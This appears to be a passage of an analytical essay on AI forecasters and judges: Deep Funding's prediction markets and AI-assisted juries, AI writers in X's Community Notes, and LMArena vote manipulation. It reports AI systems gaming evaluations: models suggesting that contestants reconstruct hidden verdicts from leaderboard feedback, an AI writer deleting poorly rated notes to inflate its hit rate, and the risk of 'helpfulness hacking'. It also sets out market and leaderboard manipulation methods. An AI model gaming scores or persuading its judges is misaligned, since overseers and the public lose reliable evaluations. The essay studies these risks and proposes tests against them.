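Hudson's experiment comes closest to the forecasting side of the problem, and the 2024 study with human evaluators to the human side. Research on AI traders doesn't include human evaluators. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), for example, ten AI agents traded based on random draws, so they had nobody to persuade. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), language models traded shares that paid out according to the answer to a yes-or-no question.

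Testing an agent is a better way to find out whether it would influence a judge than asking it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine kinds of test. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions. Their answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well. Training a model on its own record improved some of these predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was predicting. In that case the forecaster affected its own outcome, although this may have been a side effect of the training.

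A foundation could run the missing experiment with the payments it already uses. An agent would privately forecast a panellist's score for a proposal. A computer would then generate a rival forecast, either 0.2 higher or lower with equal probability. The agent would know the rival was random, and the foundation would pay it $100 times the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors. If the rival is lower, the agent in effect holds 40 tokens and gains if the panellist's score rises, while if the rival is higher, it holds minus 40 and gains if the score falls. The agent would then write the summary that the panellist reads.

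A coin flip determines which direction pays, so the agent's honest opinion of the proposal can't explain a difference between the two groups. If panellists give higher scores when the rival forecast is lower, the rival forecast has affected the summaries. The cause might be anchoring rather than the stake, so the agent should receive a flat fee on half the proposals. The stake's effect is how much larger the difference is when the agent's pay depends on accuracy.

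If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the foundation would need about 500 verdicts in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. A typical grant round could supply far fewer. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require a quarter as many verdicts.

The experiment should include agents with different histories, because a payment mentioned in a prompt may have little effect on a model that has never learned from one. Researchers could test an ordinary model, a model they had trained on its forecasting score while it wrote summaries for simulated panellists, and the agents left after many rounds of keeping only the most accurate. If only the trained or selected agents influenced the human panellists, a foundation's choice of model would matter less than how it rewarded and replaced its forecasters afterwards.

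## Deep Funding, a market where AI models predict a jury

Deep Funding divides grants among the open-source projects that Ethereum relies on, and it already has most of the parts of that missing experiment. Traders and AI models bet on how much credit a jury would give each project, while an AI tool built partly on one contestant's estimates advises the jurors. But the organisers did not design it as an experiment, so it is hard to tell what caused its results.

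After the GG23 contest, Gitcoin recommended running prediction markets alongside grant rounds. Its next round, GG24, set aside $350,000 for Deep Funding to divide.

### Three markets for one pool of money

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe three kinds of market that run on a platform called Seer. The first divides the credit among the competing projects. The second estimates each project's originality, the share of its value that comes from its own work. The third divides the rest of that value among the project's dependencies, the other software it uses.

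The status update *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives an example. If a project gets 10% of the credit in the first market, it receives $35,000. If its originality is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies share the other $7,000. The actual shares were smaller, with the two leading projects, Foundry and go-ethereum, at 3.3% and 3.1% when the organisers wrote the update.

The market prices set the funding, and the jury's verdicts determine which traders profit. An originality token called UP pays the jury's score, and its opposite, DOWN, pays one minus that score. Under the Gitcoin rules for the round, a human judgment may replace the price only if the organisers suspect manipulation or the price is very volatile.

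The jury does not have to evaluate every project. In the design for the originality market, a trader's dollar buys one claim on every project, and the dollar is split equally among the claims on projects that the jury evaluates. If the jury evaluates ten of 98 projects, each of those ten claims pays 10 cents and the other 88 pay nothing. Traders exchange their claims on a project for its UP and DOWN tokens. As in the 100-proposal example, they do not know in advance which projects the jury will evaluate.

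Yeung and colleagues hope that the price will be a better estimate than the verdict itself. Suppose a project's true share is w and the jurors overrate it by b on average. A trader who knows both will buy until the price reaches

w + b

If traders can't tell which way the jurors lean, they should trade on w alone. The designers therefore suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends. This works only if nothing else reveals the jurors' bias.

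### From comparisons to shares

Jurors compare two projects at a time, choose the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. Software then finds the set of project shares that best fits all the jurors' ratios.

The ratios usually conflict. In one pattern that Gasquez describes in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a juror rates project A three times as valuable as B and B twice as valuable as C, but A only twice as valuable as C. The first two answers imply a ratio of six between A and C. The software compares the logarithm of each stated ratio with the logarithm of the fitted one. If the gap is u, the penalty is

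u²/2 when |u| is at most δ, and δ(|u| − δ/2) when it is larger

This is the Huber loss. It grows more slowly than a squared error once the gap passes the threshold δ, so extreme answers have less influence. With δ at 1, the best fit spreads the conflict evenly over the three answers and gives A 55% of the credit, B 26% and C 19%.

Jurors in the first trial also disagreed with each other. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jury's software, found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. By the same reasoning as for the *TASTE* researchers, a forecaster who always knew the majority view would match a single juror only about 72% of the time.

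Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median answer was that one project was worth five times the other, but in the shares that best fitted all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the fitting, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding, a consequence the juror could not see. Gasquez found that removing one juror's 17 comparisons from the contest's training data changed the projects' weights by an average of 34%.

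### What the trial showed

The trial took place in late 2025 with 45 projects and about 700 comparisons by the jury. In a modelling contest with 30 entries, the model that predicted the jury's verdicts most accurately won, and the organisers used its predictions to divide the money. In a separate prediction market, traders staked more than $10,000 on the same verdicts.

The organisers gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade. Five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers call this good news for a system that rewards accurate judgment, but it is weak evidence of skill. They had put about $44,000 into the market so that traders always had somebody to trade with, and they got back about $38,000. Most of the $6,000 difference presumably went to traders, so the average trader could have made money without knowing anything special about the jury.

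The organisers describe the $6,000 as the price of information, which assumes that trading brought prices closer to the jury's verdicts. They could test this by comparing the errors of the opening and closing prices, but they report neither. Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, warns in notes also called *Deep Funding* that entering the market early may have mattered more than having a good model.

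GG24 was supposed to provide a larger test. At the time of the status update, about 50 people had submitted 500 evaluations, and traders had traded only $1,500. The organisers planned to settle the market after the following grant round, GG25. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a final settlement or any payouts, so the market's accuracy in GG24 is unknown.

The small volume of trading also affects who decides the allocation. An AI model set the opening prices for the competing projects. If nobody trades, those prices determine how the $350,000 is divided, and the jury's verdicts have no effect on the split.

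### AI estimates on both sides of the bet

The model that won the trial also helped decide which projects could compete. The organisers carried over 44 projects from the trial and collected 201 new candidates. The model picked the best 80 of the new candidates, and the organisers removed 27 that were inactive or did not count as infrastructure. They then added Deep Funding's own software, for a total of 98.

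The jury never sees the 121 candidates that the model rejected, so nobody can tell from its verdicts whether the model was wrong about them. The plea bargains have the same problem, because only selected cases reach a jury. The organisers could check by sending the jury a few rejected candidates picked at random.

Jurors also saw AI estimates. Between October and December 2025, Niemerg built an app called Verdict to replace the trial's simple questionnaire. For each pair of projects, it shows an AI-written summary of both and a recommendation from a model called Nalla-1. The recommendation includes which project is rated more valuable, by how many times, and a short explanation. Niemerg wanted to give jurors "a calibration anchor" that they could accept or argue with.

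Nalla-1 relies on weights that Gasquez produced with Elo, a rating method first used for chess players. Niemerg turned these weights into a suggested answer for every pair, then told a language model to disagree with the suggestion less than 10% of the time. Niemerg also gave each project's Elo rank to the model that wrote the summaries, to help it choose suitably strong or modest language, so a juror who ignored the recommendation and read only the summaries would still have seen text influenced by Gasquez's ranking.

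There is no sign that Gasquez meant to influence the jury, since Niemerg chose the weights. But the same arrangement would help a forecaster who wanted to. Niemerg also invited model builders from earlier contests to supply recommendations for jurors, although none had done so when he wrote. A builder who accepted could have bet on the jurors' verdicts while also advising the jurors.

The influence was probably strongest on dependencies. In the trial, each project's maintainers had to compare long lists of dependencies, many of them trivial, and most of the resulting data was unusable. For GG24, Niemerg started with 13,099 project-dependency pairs, and an AI agent searched the projects' code and cut the list to 5,314. A language model then compared the remaining dependencies with each other, and Niemerg converted the results into weights.

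Verdict shows maintainers these weights already filled in and asks them to correct any they disagree with. A maintainer might review 70 dependencies and change four to seven. The same weights set the opening prices in the dependency market, so the market and the jury started from the same AI estimates. If traders don't move the prices and maintainers change little, the prices will look accurate.

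Hiding the jurors' names does not solve this problem, because the pre-filled weights were public and traders could use them to predict which way jurors might lean. In the designers' notation, b is no longer secret, so an informed trader should bet on the AI's errors as well as on the project's value.

### Contestants who started from the AI's answers

Alongside the market, Pond ran contests in which entrants predicted the jury's weights. In the dependency contest, Anas started from the pre-filled weights, treating them as the best available guide to the verdict because "most jurors probably edit only a few values" (*Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*).

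The organisers had released the jury's weights for three projects (checkpointz, Hardhat and Prysm), which together had 162 dependencies. Contestants had to predict 3,677 weights across 83 projects, so they had answers for about 4% of the task.

Anas reports that the pre-filled weights had a total error of 1.037 on those three projects, or about 0.35 per project. This error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, so credit moved from one dependency to another counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The AI and the jury therefore disagreed about where to put roughly 17% of each project's credit, on average. Anas reduced the total error to 0.910 by blending in other public data, but fitted the blend to the same 162 answers.

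Another entrant in the same thread used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The AI's ranking of the dependencies accounted for about 60% of the model's feature importance, a measure of how much each input helps the trees reduce error. Two other inputs taken from the AI weights accounted for a further 17%.

The entrant started with the pre-filled weights and trained the model only to predict how the jury's weights would differ from them, so these figures don't mean that the AI ranking explained 77% of the verdicts. If jurors usually gave the top dependency more credit than the AI had, for instance, a dependency's rank would help predict the correction. The entrant described the model as "essentially a rank-calibrator".

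Three projects were too few to learn these corrections reliably. The entrant tested the model on each project in turn after training it on the other two. The average errors imply a total of about 1.9 across the three tests. If Anas measured error the same way, the corrections made the AI's weights less accurate.

### Were the AI weights simply good?

Contestants could have done well with the AI weights because the weights influenced the jurors or because the weights were already accurate. The trial provides some evidence for the second explanation. Gasquez asked nine language models to compare the projects and collected 612 judgments. Weights based on these judgments led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jury's answers. The trial's app did not show jurors any AI suggestions, so the jurors could not have copied them.

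However, that success came from comparing well-known projects, which may be easier for a language model than dividing credit among dozens of dependencies. Gasquez also found that fitting the jury's public answers directly would have placed in the top three, so a high rank may reflect the small amount of data more than the quality of the models.

The evidence for dependencies is similar. An entrant called Ash, also in the GG24 thread, built a model from counts of how often each project's code used a dependency and from ratings by other language models. Ash does not list the pre-filled weights among its inputs. The model's total error was 1.09 on the three projects, or 1.13 when Ash tested it on projects left out of its tuning, only slightly worse than the pre-filled weights' 1.037. If the maintainers had mostly accepted whatever Verdict showed them, the pre-filled weights should have had a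 much larger advantage.

Some of the jury's answers also appear to be human choices. Three of Prysm's dependencies received exactly 20% each, which looks more like a round number someone typed than the output of Niemerg's fitting procedure. Jurors gave 11% of Hardhat's credit to the dependency immer, which all of Ash's language models had rated low. Niemerg reports that one maintainer argued for giving more weight to the dependencies the AI had ranked second and fourth, because of planned work that the AI had no information about.

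Several maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies. This is weaker support, because they were looking at the AI's list when they said it. Mehta, one of the designers, also collected almost all of this data in person or on calls with maintainers, so his questions may have affected their answers.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but we can't tell from the published data how much each contributed. As in the Kleros film trial, a forecast looks more accurate than it is when it influences the people whose judgments it predicts. If maintainers moved only halfway from the AI's weights towards the weights they would have chosen unaided, the AI misplaced about 35% of the credit by their own standards, twice the observed 17%.

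There was no control group of jurors who judged without seeing a recommendation. Verdict could hide the recommendation on a random half of the comparisons and record how often jurors pick the project that Nalla-1 would have recommended. Suppose they do so 65% of the time without the recommendation and 80% with it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 135 comparisons in each half, or somewhat more because each juror makes several comparisons. The round had collected about 200 comparisons between projects by the time of the status update, which is not far below the total of 270 or more that this test would need.

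To test the whole app, the organisers would also have to hide the summaries from some jurors or write them without using the ranking. For dependencies, they could give some maintainers the filtered list with the weights left blank. Filling in the weights would be more work for those maintainers, and hiding the summaries would remove the feature jurors liked most.

An easier check could use existing data, because jurors had judged 44 of the 98 projects in the trial without any suggestions. The organisers could compare how well Nalla-1 matches those verdicts with how well it matches the later verdicts on the same projects. The comparison would be imperfect, because the jurors changed between the rounds and Gasquez may have learned from the trial's data.

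### Learning the verdict from the scoreboard

Some contestants worked out the jury's answers from the public leaderboards instead of predicting them. The leaderboards showed each entry's error, so entrants could change a few weights, resubmit and see whether the score improved. Omniacs.DAO, a team that had competed in Deep Funding for more than a year, asked ChatGPT and Grok for a strategy. The models suggested this kind of search, and the team reported that "we didn't stop it".

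In the originality contest, the team submitted random and uniform scores until it worked out the scoring formula. It then reached a top position by giving every project a score of 0.76. Identical scores can't help anyone decide which projects deserve more money.

On 3 June 2026, the organisers released jury weights for 50 of the 98 projects. An entrant called Achankun, whose write-up appears in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, copied them and gave the other 48 projects almost no weight. The entry's error fell from 0.2555 to practically zero, and it took first place. If the organisers had used this entry to divide the $350,000, nearly half the projects would have received almost no money.

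Contests can guard against this by keeping some verdicts hidden until the end. In the trial's thread, an entrant called kwachunling reports that a model reached the top ten on the provisional leaderboard and then scored no points on the hidden data. Deep Funding also kept hidden verdicts in GG24, so we can't tell from the public ranks who would win. The ranks still show that AI models asked to improve a score may look for the answers instead of learning to predict the judges. Feedback should therefore be rare enough that entrants can't reconstruct the verdicts from it.

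### Do manipulators lose money?

The organisers argue that traders who correct a manipulated price profit from the manipulator's losses. In the status update, they give the example of a project that pushes its originality price to 100% and then receives a score of 80%.

The argument leaves out the grant. Suppose the developers of the project with 10% of the credit and an originality of 80% spend $1,500 on UP tokens at an average price of 90 cents. They receive 1,667 tokens. If the jury confirms the 80% score, the tokens pay $1,333, so the developers lose about $167. But if their purchase pushes the closing price to 100% and that price sets the split, the project keeps all $35,000, including $7,000 that would otherwise have gone to its dependencies. After the loss on the tokens, the developers are $6,833 better off.

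This calculation assumes that the manipulated price lasts until the close, that nobody overrides it and that the jury evaluates the project on its merits. It also assumes that $1,500 can move the price far enough, which depends on how much money is behind the market. The table starts at a price of 80 cents and uses the simple pricing rule from the earlier example of pushing a price. Seer uses a different version of this rule, so the exact figures would differ.

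| Money in the pool | Price after spending $1,500 | Trading loss | Extra funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 | 95.3 cents | $167 | $5,353 |
| $4,800 | 83.5 cents | $33 | $1,227 |
| $48,000 | 80.4 cents | $4 | $138 |

A pool of $480 is plausible, because each market would have about $450 if the organisers divided the trial's $44,000 equally among 98 originality markets. A larger pool makes the price harder to move but reduces the manipulator's loss, so the extra funding is more than 30 times the loss in every row.

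The project in the example is unusually large. For go-ethereum, which has 3.1% of the credit, the same purchase in the smallest pool would bring in about $1,660, still ten times the loss. Any project with more than about 0.3% of the credit would make a net gain if it started at the same originality score.

The spot checks in the original design make the penalty even smaller. Under that design, the developers would spend $1,500 on claims to every project and use only the claims on their own project to buy UP tokens. If the jury evaluates ten of the 98 projects, they lose $16.67 if theirs is among them and nothing otherwise. Their average loss is $1.70, and other traders can expect to earn at most that much by correcting the price.

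Manipulators may also be able to change the verdict. The organisers had collected only 50 originality judgments for 98 projects, so a single juror could decide a project's score. If a friendly juror gave 95% instead of 80%, the developers' tokens would pay $1,583, giving them an $83 trading profit on top of the extra funding. Niemerg has proposed requiring every project to supply at least one person to complete the evaluation before it can receive money. This would bring in jurors who know the software well, but it would also give every project a juror with an interest in the result.

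Seer gives successful model builders trading credits, letting them keep any profit and return only what is left after a loss. A builder connected to a project could therefore use Seer's money to manipulate the project's price.

This shows that the trading loss alone is a poor deterrent to manipulation when the price controls a much larger sum, but not that anybody manipulated the GG24 market. Gasquez's notes include a similar warning that a project might find it worthwhile to move the market at the last minute to increase its share.

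### How far the safeguards reach

Besides the trading loss, Deep Funding's defences include hiding the jurors and keeping the sample secret, which both help against outcome manipulation. They help much less against a project that pushes up its own price, because that project profits even without knowing who the jurors are.

Yeung and colleagues assume random sampling in their calculations for originality, but elsewhere they propose evaluating projects that have volatile prices or that someone has paid to have evaluated. Choosing projects this way directs the jury towards suspicious cases, but it also lets traders influence which forecasts the jury checks, as does Buterin's idea of judging heavily traded items more often.

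Paid re-evaluation is a better answer to price manipulation. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can pay for a jury to assess it, and the verdict can then replace the price. A manipulator who anticipates this would not expect to gain extra funding. But somebody must notice the manipulation in time and be willing to pay. If the $7,000 in the example comes from 70 dependencies, each loses $100 on average, and none may think an evaluation is worth buying. If the manipulator buys in the last few minutes, there is no time for an evaluation.

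The organisers can also override suspicious prices. Gitcoin's example is models that assign zero to every project except one, which would be easy to spot, but a rise from 80% to 95% for one project's originality could pass for an honest opinion. Using the average price over several weeks, or the price at a randomly chosen moment, would make a late purchase much less effective.

A committee of three reviews the jury's evaluations and accepts only those with strong reasons. It can reject careless answers and obvious favouritism, which matters because anyone with an Ethereum Name Service account (a readable name for a blockchain address) can submit evaluations. The organisers acknowledge that the committee has a great deal of power over who profits. One member, Mehta, also runs the round, and the other two come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects are among those competing.

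The committee may also favour verdicts that follow the AI's advice. Verdict gives jurors an explanation with each recommendation, and the analysts in Anthropic's experiment often repeated their agent's arguments without saying so. A juror who does the same will appear to have a well-reasoned opinion, while one who disagrees has to write an argument from scratch. The committee could check for this by comparing the acceptance rates of evaluations that agree with Nalla-1 and those that disagree.

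## Community Notes, AI leaderboards and public betting markets

The social network X has a system similar to Deep Funding's but much larger. AI accounts write fact-checks, tens of thousands of volunteers judge them, and the accounts whose fact-checks do best are allowed to write more.

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers propose short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to all its users only if the ratings give it "helpful" status. Since September 2025, AI accounts have been able to write notes but not rate them. Each note an AI account submits is in effect a bet that the raters will approve it, although the account doesn't state a probability. The account's reputation is at stake, because the verdicts on its past notes determine how many notes it may write.

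### A verdict that needs agreement between opponents

X does not simply count votes. Its software looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain that the software models each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, and iₙ is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. The software estimates all of these from the ratings and shows the note if iₙ is high enough.

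Suppose 90 raters lean one way, ten lean the other, and all are equally generous in their ratings. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group find a note helpful, its overall approval is 84%. The formula attributes the gap between the groups to viewpoint and bases the note's score on the midpoint, 60%. A note that 70% of each group finds helpful has lower overall approval but a higher score.

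This makes it hard for one faction to push its notes through just by outnumbering others. The software also pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings, so a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it. But the formula doesn't check facts, so it can pass a false note that appeals to both sides or fail a true one that one side resents.

### Earning the right to write

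*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated tests that a new AI account must pass. The description is the operator's own, because the researchers work on Community Notes. X looks at the last 50 notes the account has submitted. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model trained on earlier human ratings then scores the notes. At least 30% must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

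No human therefore has to approve a note before X admits its author. As in distilled judgment, X uses a model's predictions of the raters' verdicts in place of the verdicts themselves. The standard is low, since an account can pass even if 70% of its notes score no better than the bottom fifth of helpful ones. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes and only five failed the model's test. Most of the others either never submitted 50 notes or passed but published nothing.

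After X admits an AI note writer, human ratings affect how many notes it can submit each day. X sets the daily limit using the writer's hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total number of notes. One version of the calculation leaves out notes that have too few ratings for a verdict.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus not helpful, per day |
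|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore multiplies an account's net output of helpful notes by 20. Among human-written notes with enough ratings, raters find 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would let an AI account write about five notes a day. X also limits an account to two notes a day if raters find eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict not helpful.

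X also lets successful accounts see ratings as they arrive, so they can delete a note that is doing badly. A deleted note still counts in the total, but not as a rejection. Suppose an account submits 100 notes, of which raters would find 20 helpful and reject 10. Its hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If it deletes the 10 rejected notes in time, the same 100 submissions give it a hit rate of 20% and a limit of 500 notes a day.

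The largest AI writer automatically deletes some of its notes, sometimes after only three ratings. Deletion saves the raters' time, as Miller and colleagues point out, but it also makes the hit rate a worse measure of how well a writer predicts the raters, because the writer can withdraw a note that seems likely to fail after seeing some of its ratings. Miller and colleagues sensibly count deleted notes as low quality in their comparisons.

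### Who writes the notes

Within months, AI accounts were writing a large share of Community Notes. In November 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* that eight of them wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. The online publication Indicator reported that eight AI accounts, which it described as anonymous bots, wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

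DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate the programme. Miller and colleagues call X's system the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of all ratings. It submitted notes on roughly 1,400 posts a day, nearly three times the limit for one account in the table. Miller and colleagues confirm that it uses several accounts, so a limit on each account does little to restrain an operator who can open more.

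The Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and has to meet the same quotas, and its code is public. Still, the company that sets the rules is also the biggest competitor. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) warned that a few operators of high-volume accounts could game the system or introduce a consistent bias. The rating formula would catch a bias that divides left from right, but it might miss one that both sides share or neither notices, such as consistently ignoring certain topics.

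The Community Writer's choice of posts could produce such a gap. It uses one model to predict which posts will receive a helpful note and another to predict whether raters will like its draft. In the largest stream of candidate posts, the first model discards 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those that later received a human-written note that raters found helpful. This saves effort, but a system rewarded for favourable ratings then selects the cases that raters see. Human writers partly correct for this because they can write about any post. Among posts with a helpful note, 30% had no note from any AI writer.

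### Comparing AI and human notes

Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes and people wrote 392,451 from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

The AI and human writers covered different posts, which may explain some of the AI writers' roughly twofold lead in these figures. X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have already flagged, so somebody probably wants a note on them, while people also write about obscure posts that few raters will ever see. Only 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human notes received a verdict. Purnell projects that X could nearly double the number of AI notes it shows if raters also judged 7,040 notes that had too few ratings. That assumes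 raters would like those notes as much as the ones they chose to rate, which is uncertain.

Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in a field experiment, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months, and it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

On the same posts, the simple comparison instead favoured human notes, with X showing 18% of them and 13% of the AI notes. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so the human note came first on 66% of the posts that had both kinds. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings. The share of notes that X shows is therefore a poor measure of writing quality in either study.

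Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings instead, counting helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. AI notes scored higher than human notes on average, but the advantage came mostly from raters in the centre and on the left. It was about 0.10 among politically neutral raters, nearly the same among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. In their main model, which places raters on a continuous scale, raters well to the right preferred human notes.

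When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal in 71% of cases. The rater preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. This advantage is small and applies to one AI writer, which has since competed with much better-resourced ones.

### Helpful or accurate

Li and colleagues, who include members of the Community Notes team, warn that an AI model trained to earn high ratings might learn to write inaccurate notes that persuade raters with neutral language and impressive sources. They call this "helpfulness hacking". As models improve, they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, and volunteers who spend a minute or two on a note might not notice when it is wrong.

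The same paper proposed predicting the ratings that many kinds of users would give, then training models with the predicted score as the reward. X has since built something similar. One of the Community Writer's two writing models was further trained on what people found helpful in the past, and a separate model trained on Community Notes data filters the drafts. Unlike a forecaster in the foundation's scheme, the Community Writer writes the text that people judge, so it can raise its success rate by changing that text as well as by choosing better cases.

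Nobody has published a test of whether this training made notes less accurate. The studies by Purnell, by Li and Bakker, and by Miller and colleagues all measure raters' opinions. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers.

When raters gave reasons for their ratings in Li and Bakker's experiment, they were more likely to praise AI notes than human notes for good sources and unbiased language, and less likely to call them argumentative or speculative. But among unfavourable ratings, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes, 24.0% against 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Purnell found almost the same pattern in a much larger sample, with 31.9% for AI notes and 31.6% for human ones. The AI writers' advantage seems to lie in tone and sourcing, and there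 is no sign that raters find fewer errors in their notes. This doesn't show that the notes mislead anyone, since better sources are a real improvement, and Li and Bakker found that the news sites their AI writer cited had somewhat better ratings for factual reporting than those that people cited.

Raters complained much more often that a post didn't need a note when an AI had written it. Purnell counted 277,282 such complaints in seven months. The AI writers tended to correct jokes or to fact-check details that had little to do with the post's point.

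X could test for helpfulness hacking by sending professional fact-checkers a random sample of approved notes without saying who wrote them. If 97% of human notes and 92% of AI notes were accurate, checking about 320 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Community Writer alone produces several times that many approved notes in a month. The fact-checkers should also check notes from before and after each round of training on ratings, because a decline in accuracy would suggest that training was teaching the AI to persuade.

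Raters do catch some errors. CJR found two AI notes that described Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term, and raters approved neither. In October 2025, an AI account proposed a note that wrongly dated a new video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted. A proposed note can mislead people before raters reach a verdict, and the quota system penalizes that no more than any other unsuccessful note.

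Accurate notes can also fail to appear. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in a Los Angeles mayoral election. Both people and AI accounts proposed corrections, but none got enough agreement to be shown. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November midterms.

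A writer that wants a high hit rate therefore has reason to avoid contested subjects. According to Purnell, X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 22.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. These percentages are not exactly hit rates, but if they were, the quota would allow about 248 notes a day on politics and 500 on celebrities and entertainment. The rule could lead AI writers to avoid the false claims that matter most, even if every note they publish is true.

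In February 2026, X began letting raters change a note's text as well as judge it. An AI model drafts a "collaborative note" and rewrites it using raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The AI model was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Ratings improved most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, which indicates that some raters were checking the substance. But X showed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part.

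### Votes that rank AI models

On chatbot leaderboards, AI models are the candidates. A visitor to LMArena, the best-known of these sites, types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two models' scores. LMArena rescales the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of ten points means winning about 51.4% of the time. Models near each other in the ranking may be separated by only a few points, so a small change in the votes can reorder them.

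Because all the scores are fitted together, a vote between two other models can affect A's rank. If A has often beaten C, anything that raises C's score makes A's wins over C count for more. The ranking also depends on which models take part and which questions people ask.

Two 2025 papers estimated how many dishonest votes could change the ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated roughly a thousand. Min, Pang and colleagues, using about 1.7 million past votes, found that a few hundred could be enough to improve a model's position. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) went beyond dishonest voting. It used a public set of more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models to calculate how far each model could rise.

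| Method | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Casting dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Asking questions that suit the model | 15 places |
| Entering extra copies of other models | 15 places |
| Extra copies and suitable questions together | 45 places |

In the combined test, only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. When testing dishonest votes and suitable questions, Fleisig and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 added votes, about a tenth of the data. But a rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, and choosing suitable questions moved some models with only 500.

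Choosing questions is the hardest method to police because every vote can be honest, so checks for dishonest voters would miss it. For example, a model that is unusually good in Hungarian will rise on the leaderboard if more people ask questions in Hungarian and vote for the answer they prefer. This is another case of influencing which items the judges see.

Some distortion happens without manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or removing one company's family of models could move an unrelated model by one to four places, although random changes in the data account for part of this. Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that private testing before release had given some developers an unfair advantage on LMArena, a claim the site disputes.

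Fleisig and colleagues ran their tests on a dataset, not a live ranking. They found that the number of added votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a rise that took 2,000 votes in their data would take about 100,000 on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. The 2025 estimates are much lower, probably because the number needed depends heavily on how close the rivals' scores are and how many votes the particular model has. LMArena's specialised leaderboards, for coding and search, are easier to manipulate because they are about the size of the test data.

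LMArena already tries to detect bots and removes answers in which a model gives its own name. After working with Huang and colleagues, it also planned to require logins and add further checks that voters are human. These measures make it harder to cast many votes, but they don't address the choice of questions or the entry of extra models.

For those problems, Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar questions equal weight and limiting how many similar models anyone can enter. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest rise that extra models produced from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

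### Bets on the top of the leaderboard

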